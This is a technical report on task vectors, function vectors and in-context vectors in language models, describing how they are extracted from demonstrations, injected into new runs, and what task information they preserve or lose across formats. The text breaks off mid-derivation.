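# What Task and Function Vectors Keep and Lose from Their Source Demonstrations

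## How demonstrations are turned into a vector

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the text "hot → cold, up → down, day →", a capable model will continue with "night". The two finished pairs are the demonstrations, and "day" is the query. The prompt doesn't mention opposites, so the model has to infer the rule from the pairs.

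In 2023 several groups of researchers found that they could copy part of a model's internal state during a run with demonstrations, insert it into a fresh run without any, and often get the model to perform the same task. The copied state is a vector, a list of numbers, called a task vector, function vector or in-context vector depending on how it is computed. This report calls all three "extracted vectors". They can save computation, because a model otherwise has to process the demonstrations for every new query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives this repeated processing as a main reason for wanting something more compact. Extracted vectors are also of scientific interest, since a vector that can stand in for the examples is a clue to what the model took from them. But a vector can get the task performed without carrying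 over everything the examples conveyed, and how much it leaves out depends a good deal on how it is computed.

### One prompt inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word and arrow in the example is one token. The model turns every token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model used in much of the early research, has 28 layers.

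A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings in a weighted mix of what it finds there. Heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

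When the last arrow in the prompt enters the first layer, its vector encodes little more than "arrow", and it would be much the same in a prompt about capital cities. By the last layer, the vector has to yield "night". In between, attention heads must have added information about the word "day" and about how "hot" relates to "cold" and "up" to "down". Todd and colleagues found that the heads with the most influence on this process attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, here "cold" and "down". If the model forms a summary of the task anywhere, the last arrow is a sensible place to look for it.

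### Copying the state at the last arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started from a hypothesis about the division of labour between layers. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer. Their hypothesis is that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the early layers, which turn the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and $f$ stands for the later layers, which apply $\theta$ to the query $x$ without using $S$ again. It is not obvious that a real model can be divided this way, because every layer has access to both $S$ and $x$.

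Hendel and colleagues tested this with two runs. In the antonym example, the first run processes the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, up → down, big →". The experimenter copies the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$ and uses it as the task vector. The dummy query keeps "day" out of the vector, since the arrow can attend to the query before it in the layers up to $L$. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.) The second run processes only "day →", a zero-shot prompt (one with no demonstrations). After layer $L$, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector and lets the remaining layers finish. "Day" can still influence the answer because heads in the later layers can attend to its position.

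This kind of overwriting is activation patching, in which a value from one run replaces the corresponding value in another. Here the patched model retained roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the full demonstrations in its prompt.

A single copied state could easily reflect the particular demonstration pairs and dummy query used to make it. Hendel and colleagues checked this by making 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and dummy queries in LLaMA 7B. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. In a tougher test, they gave the model demonstrations of one task while patching in the vector of another. With demonstrations of "next letter" in the prompt and the vector for "make uppercase" at the arrow, the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. So the later layers seem to rely mostly on the state at that position, even when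 the prompt contains contrary examples.

Even so, the vector is not necessarily a pure representation of the task. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems such as linear regression, and found that their task vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the query. In deeper models, the task information appeared to spread over several layers. These small models formed task vectors only when the prompt had no separator between input and output. The researchers guess that a large pre-trained model already has a meaning for a separator such as "→" and uses the token to anchor its summary, while a small model trained from scratch treats the arrow as just a placeholder. If that is right, task information collects at the arrow because of what the large model learned from ordinary text, and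 there is no guarantee that all of it collects there.

The name "task vector" also causes confusion because Ilharco and colleagues had coined it slightly earlier for the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task. That difference is as large as the model and requires training. Hendel and colleagues knew of the clash and reused the term because the motivation was similar. Their vector has only $d$ numbers, comes from running the model on a prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged.

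### Summing the outputs of a few heads

The state at the arrow contains everything that any component has added there. Todd and colleagues wanted to find which attention heads carry the task and build a vector from only those heads.

They begin with a set $P_t$ of prompts for a task $t$, each with ten demonstrations and a query, and include only prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer highest. For every head they average the output at the last position over 100 such prompts:

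$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they need a run in which the task information is missing, so that putting some of it back makes a visible difference. They get one by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations. The antonym prompt might become "hot → down, up → cold, day →", which keeps the words and the layout but no longer pairs them by any rule. Into this run they patch the average output of one single head, and they record how much the probability of the correct answer $y_q$ rises:

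$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde p)[y_q]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\tilde p)[y_q]$ is the probability the model then gives to $y_q$, and $:=$ marks the replacement. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. It is called indirect because it isolates the part of the demonstrations' influence that passes through that one head. If "night" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.16 once the head's output has been swapped, the effect is 0.06.

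They repeat this for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task. They average each head's effects within each task, then average those means across all tasks. They rank the heads by this score, called the average indirect effect.

GPT-J has 448 heads. The ten with the highest scores make up the set $\mathcal{A}$ (not the $\mathcal{A}$ of Hendel and colleagues), and these are the function-vector heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs on the task in question:

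$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For larger models, Todd and colleagues used more heads, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The heads are in different layers, but the sum of their outputs is added at a single layer. The justification is that the residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers share roughly the same space.

All tasks share the same set of heads $\mathcal{A}$, because the ranking averages over tasks (18 of them in GPT-J). Only the heads' average outputs differ from task to task. A task that depends on other heads will therefore get a poor vector. There is some evidence of this in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), where function vectors did well on tasks where the leading heads had large indirect effects, such as naming capitals,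 and badly where those effects were small, such as rewriting toxic sentences.

Scoring heads one at a time ignores how they work together, as Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. Two heads that help only in combination would each score close to zero and so would not be selected.

### A direction from pairs of texts

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou developed in-context vectors at about the same time, focusing on style and behaviour. Their demonstrations are pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and a civil rewrite of it. According to Brumley and colleagues and to Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) in *LIVE*, the method records the model's hidden states for both texts in each pair and subtracts one from the other. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and keeps that direction as the vector.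 Peng and colleagues explain that the vector should lie close to the model's representation of the output and far from its representation of the input.

*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for this family of methods, gives the general formula for a layer as

$$v = \mathrm{PCA}\big(\{h(x^+) - h(x^-)\}\big)$$

with $x^+$ for the texts that show the wanted behaviour and $x^-$ for their counterparts. One detail is easy to overlook. Principal component analysis returns an axis with no preferred end, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid answers, and the wrong one would push the model towards the toxic sentences. The framework's remedy is to project both groups of texts onto $v$ and flip the sign if the wanted texts come out lower on average.

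This method doesn't require searching for influential heads or having a set of correct answers. But the direction reflects whatever distinguishes the two sides of the pairs. If the civil rewrites are also longer than the originals, the vector may well encode some of that added length as well as civility.

### Putting the vector back

Adding an extracted vector to a new run, or writing it over a hidden state, is called injection. For the additive case the rule is

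$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The overwriting of Hendel and colleagues fits the same form. Yang, Cho and colleagues write their vector as the difference between the hidden state with demonstrations and the hidden state without, so that adding it with $\alpha = 1$ cancels the old state exactly. That cancellation has a side effect. It wipes out whatever the arrow had already gathered about "day" by that layer, while adding a function vector leaves it in place.

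The experimenter chooses the layer and the strength, which are not derived from the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tried each layer on a development set and kept the most accurate, which was at a similar intermediate depth in all their models. Todd and colleagues added the function vector about a third of the way up (layer 9 in GPT-J) with no strength factor, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$. When Brumley and colleagues varied the strength, the model's text became incoherent.

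In-context vectors are injected at every layer and every token position, and their effect depends heavily on the injection strength. Brumley and colleagues had to search for a good strength for each task. Values that were too low had little effect, and the value above which the model lost fluency varied widely between tasks. Some methods based on function vectors also have an adjustable strength. *Beyond Demonstrations* (2025) describes injecting head outputs back where they came from, scaled by a factor $\beta$.

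Xiong and colleagues still used all three recipes as baselines in October 2026, with $\alpha = 0.1$ for in-context vectors and a scan over all layers for the other two. They chose the layer that made the model most likely to reproduce its own completions from the run with demonstrations, whether or not those completions were correct, whereas in 2023 Hendel and colleagues chose the layer that gave the most correct answers.

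### Reading and extraction

Whether that difference in the standard of comparison matters depends on what the vector is for. Meaning can be lost at two steps between the person who writes the demonstrations and the model that runs with the vector. First, when the prompted model reads the demonstrations, it may infer something other than what the writer intended. Second, the extracted vector may carry less than what the prompted model inferred, or something different.

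Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use a formula that helps to keep them apart. It comes from a theory on which in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. With $c$ for a candidate task,

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \int P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c \mid S)\, dc$$

The factor $P(c \mid S)$ is how strongly the demonstrations point the model to each candidate task, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is how the model would answer if that candidate were the task. A reading error occurs when $P(c \mid S)$ favours the wrong candidate. Extraction then replaces the whole distribution with one vector, which may not preserve a spread over several candidates. Both kinds of failure are real, although this picture is theoretical and doesn't require the model to literally compute an integral.

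The opening prompt, "Hot → cold, up → down", fits both the rule "give the opposite" and the rule "name the low end of the scale". Both rules can give "night" for "day", but for "cold" the first gives "hot" and the second gives "cold". If the demonstrator meant the low end of the scale and the prompted model answers "hot", the intended meaning was lost before anyone extracted a vector. A vector that also produces "hot" correctly reproduces the prompted model's answer.

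A model can also infer the wrong task from unambiguous examples. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) recounts earlier findings that models often keep much of their in-context performance when the demonstrations have false labels, but that larger models can learn new input-label pairings that conflict with their training. What a model infers therefore depends on both the examples and its earlier training, and the balance varies by model.

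Most of the following cases depend on faithfulness, which concerns only extraction. A vector is faithful if the model with the vector behaves like the prompted model on every query, including its mistakes. Equal accuracy doesn't show this, because two models can both be right 60% of the time and disagree on most of the queries they get wrong. Kwon and colleagues therefore compare the predicted probabilities themselves. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained vectors directly on correct answers, without extracting them from anything, and matched or beat the prompted model. Such vectors can do the task better, but wherever one beats the demonstrations, it no longer records what the model took from them. Choosing the injection layer by accuracy carries a milder form of the same risk.

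A preference can be lost when the model processes the demonstrations or when the vector is extracted, and the results may look the same. The only way to tell which step failed is to run the prompted model on the same queries. Suppose a user's demonstrations give brief replies to casual questions and thorough replies to medical ones, but the model with the injected vector answers everything briefly. If the prompted model does too, it didn't pick up the preference, and clearer demonstrations might help. If the prompted model still answers medical questions thoroughly, the preference was lost in extraction, and the user can't fix that with more careful demonstrations.

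### Averages over prompts the model got right

Two choices in the recipe of Todd and colleagues have consequences well beyond one-word tasks. One is the averaging. Suppose a head's output on prompt $i$ is a part $\mu$ common to all prompts for the task plus a part $\varepsilon_i$ peculiar to that prompt. The average over $n$ prompts is

$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i$$

If the parts peculiar to each prompt are independent and centred on zero, averaging over 100 prompts shrinks them to about a tenth of their usual size. This is desirable for a single clear task. Peng and colleagues, who train vectors for questions about images, draw a new random set of 32 demonstrations for each query so that the vector does not pick up the characteristics of individual demonstrations.

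Averaging weakens information that appears in only a few prompts, which is a problem when that information matters. If 5 prompts in 100 contain an exception that adds a vector $u$ to the head's output, the average retains $0.05u$, which may well be too weak to change an answer. Averaging most affects such minority cases, meaning demonstrations, queries or people that differ from most of the source examples. It equally affects anything that depends on the query, because each of the 100 prompts ends with its own query. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues comes from a single prompt, so it avoids this loss but retains that prompt's incidental features.

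*From Compression to Expression* (2025) separates two effects of adding demonstrations to each prompt. Vectors for the same task vary less, and their mean moves away from the zero-shot state towards an "ideal" vector, the one that unlimited demonstrations would give. Averaging over many ten-demonstration prompts reduces the variation, but the average converges on the ten-demonstration mean, however far that is from the ideal.

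The other choice is to average only over prompts that the model answers correctly. This suits the original aim, which was to find the mechanism behind successful in-context learning. But the resulting function vector describes the model's state when it answers correctly, and the prompted model is not always in that state. When demonstrations allow two readings, this filter removes prompts where the model's reading led to an answer marked wrong, which shifts the vector towards the reading used in the answer key. If the model regularly fails on unusual queries, the filter removes those too.

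Todd and colleagues applied a similar filter when they tested the vectors, counting only queries that the prompted model gets right, and they report that results on GPT-J hardly changed without it. This suggests that their test scores don't depend much on that filter, but measuring how filtering the source prompts affects the vector would need a separate comparison. For antonyms and capitals, the effect is probably small. A user's preferences have no predefined correct answers, so anyone who applies the method to them must first decide which of the model's replies count as correct.

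## One-word tasks: antonyms, capitals and translations

The first experiments on extracted vectors used tasks with one-word answers, which are easy to score. In 2023 Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 simple tasks and concentrated on six: give the opposite of a word, capitalise its first letter, name a country's capital, translate an English word into French, put a verb into the past tense, and make a noun plural. The datasets ranged from 197 country-capital pairs to 4,705 English-French pairs. They left cognates out of the translation data, since a model could get those partly right by copying.

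### How much of the task came back

They tested each function vector in two settings. One was a zero-shot prompt. The other had ten demonstrations with shuffled answers. An answer counted as right if the model's most probable next token was the first token of the correct word. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled | Shuffled with vector |
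|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The models date from 2021 to 2023 and are weak by today's standards, but later work still builds on or disputes this result.

Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the prompted model answers correctly, so 57.5% means that the vector restored a little over half of GPT-J's successes. If the prompted model gets 60 of 100 antonyms right and the vector reproduces 30 of those, the score is 50%. The other 40 queries are excluded, even if the vector would have answered some of them correctly.

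With shuffled demonstrations and no vector, GPT-J already scored 39.1%. Such a prompt still shows that the answers are single words and, for example, that they are in French. Adding the function vector to this prompt restored far more of the model's performance than adding it to a query without demonstrations. Much of what the vector lacks therefore seems to be information that shuffled demonstrations can still supply, such as the form of the answer. The pattern was stronger with a cruder vector, the average hidden state at the last position, which raised GPT-J's score to 79.5% with shuffled demonstrations but only to 9.5% without any.

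Scores also varied widely between tasks. In a later experiment in the same paper, GPT-J's zero-shot score with the vector was 83.2% for capitals, 44.7% for French and 19.7% for the past tense. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, the sentiment of film reviews and the sports that athletes play had very little effect. The researchers did not test tasks that the model performed poorly when prompted with demonstrations, so the figures cover only tasks it had picked up from them.

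A low score can come from how the vector is added to the model, even if the vector contains the task. On the past tense, GPT-J did better when the researchers added each head's average output at that head's own layer instead of adding the sum at a single layer, so at least some of the shortfall there came from the injection method. The same change made French translation worse.

Hendel and colleagues scored every query, including those the prompted model got wrong, which reveals differences that the filter would hide. On "next letter", GPT-J was right 86% of the time with demonstrations and 100% with a task vector, so the vector was not faithful to the demonstrations even though it improved accuracy. In Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, accuracy on English to Spanish fell from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector. On Spanish to English, it fell only from 82% to 76%. The prompted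 model did about equally well in both directions, so the larger loss on English to Spanish must come from the vector or its injection.

LLaMA 13B lost only four points on English to Spanish. Perhaps changing one hidden state isn't enough to make a small model trained mostly on English answer in another language, but the experiment doesn't test that. Task vectors may generally work less well for translation, since *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports lower zero-shot accuracy with them on translation (62%) than on linguistic tasks (83%).

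### The same vectors in ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether a vector taken from a list of word pairs also works in prompts that don't look like such a list. They placed the query word $x$ in an ordinary sentence and let GPT-J continue, adding the antonym vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted a success if the right antonym appeared within five tokens.

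| Sentence | GPT-J alone | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A sentence about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most surprising because its sentence calls for a synonym, but with the vector, GPT-J gave antonyms instead. It completed the sentence with "correct" for "erroneous" and "heal" for "injure". The vector also led GPT-J to give the meaning of "marriage" as "divorce" in the dictionary sentence.

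The past-tense vector, which scored 19.7% in the question-and-answer format, produced the right verb 49 to 67% of the time in four of the five sentences. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scoring is more lenient here and the model receives the vector several times. Still, these results make it unlikely that the vector lacked the past tense.

With the capitals vector, GPT-J can also name a capital within a longer text. It continued a sentence about a visit to Belarus by saying that the traveller "was in Minsk", whereas without the vector it mentioned Soviet-era typewriters. Across three sentences of this kind, the capital appeared within ten tokens in 57 to 72% of cases with the vector, compared with 4 to 23% without it.

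With the English-French vector, GPT-J sometimes did more than translate a word, even though the source demonstrations contained only single words. It completed a sentence about synonyms for "link" with "lien" and then continued in French, in effect translating the sentence it had just finished. After translating "knight" as "chevalier", it began a new French sentence about reading a book. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector "has captured more than the original task it was shown".

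The same behaviour can also count as a loss. The word pairs fit both "translate this word" and "write in French", but in the demonstrations a line break and a new question always follow the French word. A vector that lost this limit would make the model keep writing in French. A vector that preserved the prompted model's task would do the same if that model had inferred the broader task from the start. Repeated injection could also explain the behaviour, because the vector pushes every new token towards French. Running the prompted model on the same sentences would separate the first two explanations, and adding the vector only once would test the third.

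### A list of likely answers?

A simpler mechanism could explain all of these results. The vector for capitals, for example, might only make the names of capitals more probable, and the model would then output the one that best fits the query.

Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's final step $D$, which yields the token probabilities, to its function vectors. The capitals vector $v_t$ decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector to words like "cards" and "stocks". These two results fit the deflating explanation. The antonym vector, however, decodes to words about reversal in general, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the French translation vector decodes to nonsense.

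To test whether the decoded words are all that matters, they built substitute vectors. Let $Q_k$ be the decoded distribution restricted to its $k$ most probable tokens. They searched for the vector

$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k, D(v)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The substitute decodes to almost exactly the same words with the same probabilities, but it has no other tie to the original vector. They then injected it into zero-shot prompts, once for the top 100 tokens and once for all 50,000 or so.

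| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a list of the top 100 words barely helps the model, which makes sense because the opposite of a word could be nearly anything. Capitals are a small, closed set, and the list alone recovers a good part of the performance, though results varied a lot between runs. So the idea that the vector is just a list of words is partly right for capitals and wrong for antonyms.

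The last column is harder to interpret because matching all 50,000 probabilities comes close to copying the original vector. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so that many probabilities are in principle more than enough to determine a vector's direction. The near-copying probably explains why the rebuilt French vector works so well even though its top tokens are meaningless. Its 42.0% is therefore not evidence that French translation consists of a word list. The remaining gaps between the first and last columns suggest that the original vector also holds something that barely affects the decoded probabilities but does affect the layers after the injection.

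The vector's effect depends on the layer where it is added, which is better evidence that it does more than raise the probability of certain words. The effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the network and is close to zero in the last layers. If the vector only raised those probabilities, adding it near the end would work as well as adding it earlier. Later layers therefore have to process the vector, and they need the query to do so.

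For the query "South Africa", the capitals vector multiplied the probability of "Pret", the first part of "Pretoria", by about 110. The probability of "London", one of the top words when the vector is decoded directly, rose less than fourfold. But the probabilities of "Johannes" and "Cape" also rose steeply, as did that of "Aleppo" for the query "Syria". The vector apparently conveys something like "a city in this country", and favours the capital only somewhat over other cities. Accuracy alone would not show this, and it can also miss partial successes. For example, GPT-J got the French for "wolf" wrong, but the token the vector favoured most was "lou", the beginning of "loup".

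A vector can also decode to the right words and have little effect. The sentiment vector decodes to "positive" and "negative", but it did very little in GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues decoded their French-to-English vector in LLaMA 13B and found "English" and "translate" among the top 20 tokens, although neither word had appeared in the prompt. A vector can work without such a readable list, though. In Pythia 12B, the corresponding vector decodes to tokens such as "in", "and" and "m", but it still gave 68% accuracy, compared with 80% for the prompted model.

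### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

In all of the zero-shot tests, the prompt contains no demonstrations that could compete with the vector. A model prompted with demonstrations can attend to them in every layer, and it may depend on details that no single state contains. Hendel and colleagues ran a relevant test in which they inserted the vector for one task into a model prompted with demonstrations of another.

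The experiment also covered two pairs of tasks besides "next letter" and "make uppercase". Without an injected vector, the model followed the demonstrations on 92 to 96% of queries in all three pairs. When the demonstrations showed "give the last item of the list" and the injected vector was for "give the first item", the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

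For simple tasks, then, the model seems to have finished processing the examples by the middle of the network, which would explain why a copy of one state can replace them. The evidence is weaker for the other two pairs than for the verbs. More than a fifth of the answers for those two pairs did not follow the vector, and the published figures don't separate answers that followed the demonstrations from plain mistakes. The test also uses a complete conflict between two clear rules. Handling an exception that affects one query in twenty might still depend on later layers attending to the demonstrations.

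### The heads the prompted model depends on

A vector could make a model perform a task through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Testing whether function-vector heads matter in ordinary in-context learning therefore requires disabling them while the demonstrations are in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

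The study tested two explanations of in-context learning against each other. The older one credits induction heads, and the newer one credits function-vector heads. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head finds the word that followed it the first time and predicts that word again. This is useful for repeated text, but it is not obvious how it would produce the opposite of a word that hasn't appeared before.

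Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads on each measure and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5 to 15% overlap in the others. The two scores are correlated, though. A typical function-vector head has an induction score around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads. Earlier studies that removed induction heads therefore also removed some function-vector heads.

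Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by leaving out any head that scored highly on the other measure. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average across tasks, which removes its contribution to a particular prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy on 19 test tasks, and the difference grew with model size. They had selected the heads using other tasks, so they had not simply picked the ones that mattered for the test.

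The function vector thus comes from components that the prompted model uses. But the sum of their average outputs may not contain everything they contribute, and in one model it evidently doesn't. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled prompts for 40 tasks and recovered most of the prompted accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. They suspect that the small size of its heads is the cause. In a model of the same name and size, Hendel and colleagues got good results on most tasks using the whole hidden state at the arrow. The tests differ, but together they suggest that the task information was present and that the selection of heads missed it.

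In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and gradually stop behaving like them, but no heads change in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

### Learning without an extractable vector

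It is difficult to say why large models form task vectors, because nobody can fully reconstruct their training history. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch. In their main problem, each input is a list of six numbers and each output is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer them from up to 63 demonstrations.

A three-layer model learned to do this, and its task vectors carried part of what it had learned. With an injected vector and no demonstrations, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with roughly 1.2 for random guessing. With the demonstrations in place, the error was somewhat lower than 0.25. In several configurations, the vector was most distinct after about four demonstrations, just before the model's own error levelled off, and became less distinct with more.

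In eight-layer models the vectors were close to useless, although in-context learning worked well. The researchers then changed the training objective to

$$\ell\big(M(P), y\big) + \ell\big(M(x'; \tau), y'\big)$$

The first term is the usual error on a prompt $P$ with demonstrations. The second is the error on a new query $x'$ when the model $M$ receives only the task vector $\tau$, which it has to form at a layer fixed in advance. The vector did about as well as the demonstrations when the model was trained with this objective and the layer was in the middle of the network or later. In-context learning stayed about as good as before.

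Two models can therefore learn equally well from demonstrations even though only one of them forms a usable task vector. When a vector fails, the model may still have correctly inferred the task from the examples and stored the result in several places. These are tiny models on artificial problems, however, so the eight-layer result does not predict what happens in large language models, which do form usable vectors for many tasks.

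### Three thousand tasks

Early studies couldn't show how many tasks the vectors work for, because researchers had picked the tasks by hand. For *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) took instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests to a language model, and kept those that allowed at least 30 different inputs with checkable answers. Other models wrote the examples. This produced 3,096 tasks, ranging from classification to rewriting a sentence with a hyperbole.

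The researchers used the method of Hendel and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, with seven demonstrations per prompt. Since many of the tasks have no single right answer, a language model scored each output from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32, near the middle as in the earlier studies, but the average correctness score there was still below 3. Tasks that begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" showed a clear gain at layer 15, while for "edit" and "describe" the choice of layer made little difference.

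Scores for format were consistently higher than scores for correctness. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector may lead the model to choose a category without conveying what the categories stand for. With shuffled demonstrations, by contrast, the vector seemed to need help with the form of the answer. The difference between the tasks may explain this, since an antonym needs no instructions beyond the relation itself, whereas a classification task may depend on labels that only the demonstrations define.

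The vectors can lose detail even when they succeed. When translating a sentence about a novel into French, the prompted model began with "Le roman" ("the novel"), while the model with the vector began with "Ce livre" ("this book"). The translations were otherwise identical. Overwriting the hidden state at the arrow may have caused the difference, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

The failures are more drastic. Given "Banana, Pen, Shark", the prompted model labelled each item with its type, while the model with the vector listed the same three words in different orders. When the task was to mark the parts of speech in a sentence, the model with the vector repeated the sentence. The prompted model attempted both tasks as intended, so it had inferred them correctly from the demonstrations, but the single vector did not capture that information. Tikhonov and colleagues suspect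 that such tasks consist of several subtasks, each with its own vector.

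## The same task shown in different formats

Todd and colleagues took all their function vectors from prompts with one layout, in which the input followed "Q:" and the output followed "A:" on the next line. A vector from such prompts could hold only the relation between the words, such as "opposite of", or it could also hold the way the prompt presented that relation, including the layout, the language and the form of the answer. If it holds both, a vector for opposites might work in one kind of prompt and fail in another, even though the task is the same.

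### Twenty templates

Todd and colleagues checked how much the layout matters by writing 20 further templates. Some replaced "Q" and "A" with "Input" and "Output" or with "text" and "label", one used an arrow, and another used "x" and "f(x)". They then added GPT-J's vectors, still taken from the original layout, to prompts in the new ones. The averages over the same six tasks were:

| Prompt | New templates, no vector | New templates, with vector | Original template, with vector |
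|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.2% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 32.3% | 76.2% | 90.8% |

The zero-shot score fell by 17.5 points and varied a lot, so Todd and colleagues are a little generous in calling the performance similar to that with the original template. But the vectors clearly still work. This result, together with those in ordinary sentences, encouraged other researchers to treat a function vector as the model's representation of the concept itself.

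However, the 20 templates don't differ much. They change the labels and punctuation, but in every one the model gets an input and has to write the answer in its own words.

### Seven concepts in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed much more. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tense, plurals, categories ("apple" to "fruit") and causes ("rain" to "wet"). They presented each concept in three formats: an open-ended list in English, the same kind of list in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. In the multiple-choice format, each demonstration gives a word, lists four lettered options and ends with the letter of the right one. For the antonym of "unveil", that is the letter for "conceal". They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 models (8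 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

They followed the method of Todd and colleagues with two changes. They scored the attention heads over all three formats, and they made one vector per prompt instead of averaging so that they could compare prompts. The same heads therefore contribute to every vector, so a difference between an English vector and a multiple-choice vector can't come from a different choice of heads.

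Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are orthogonal (at right angles). In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven different concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

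Multiple-choice prompts call for a letter and open-ended ones for a word, which could explain why their vectors differ. But when Opiełka and colleagues had the model write out the chosen option instead, the multiple-choice vectors still grouped together. They also separately examined the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. These heads were good candidates for carrying a format-free version of the task, but their outputs were also nearly orthogonal across the two question types.

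Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no part that can be read off in the same way in every format. The similarities alone don't quite establish this. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $c$, all the parts are at right angles to one another, and the relation part is exactly the same in every format. Two vectors with the same format but different relations then have the similarity

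$$\frac{|f|^2}{|f|^2 + |c|^2}$$

and two vectors with the same relation but different formats have

$$\frac{|c|^2}{|f|^2 + |c|^2}$$

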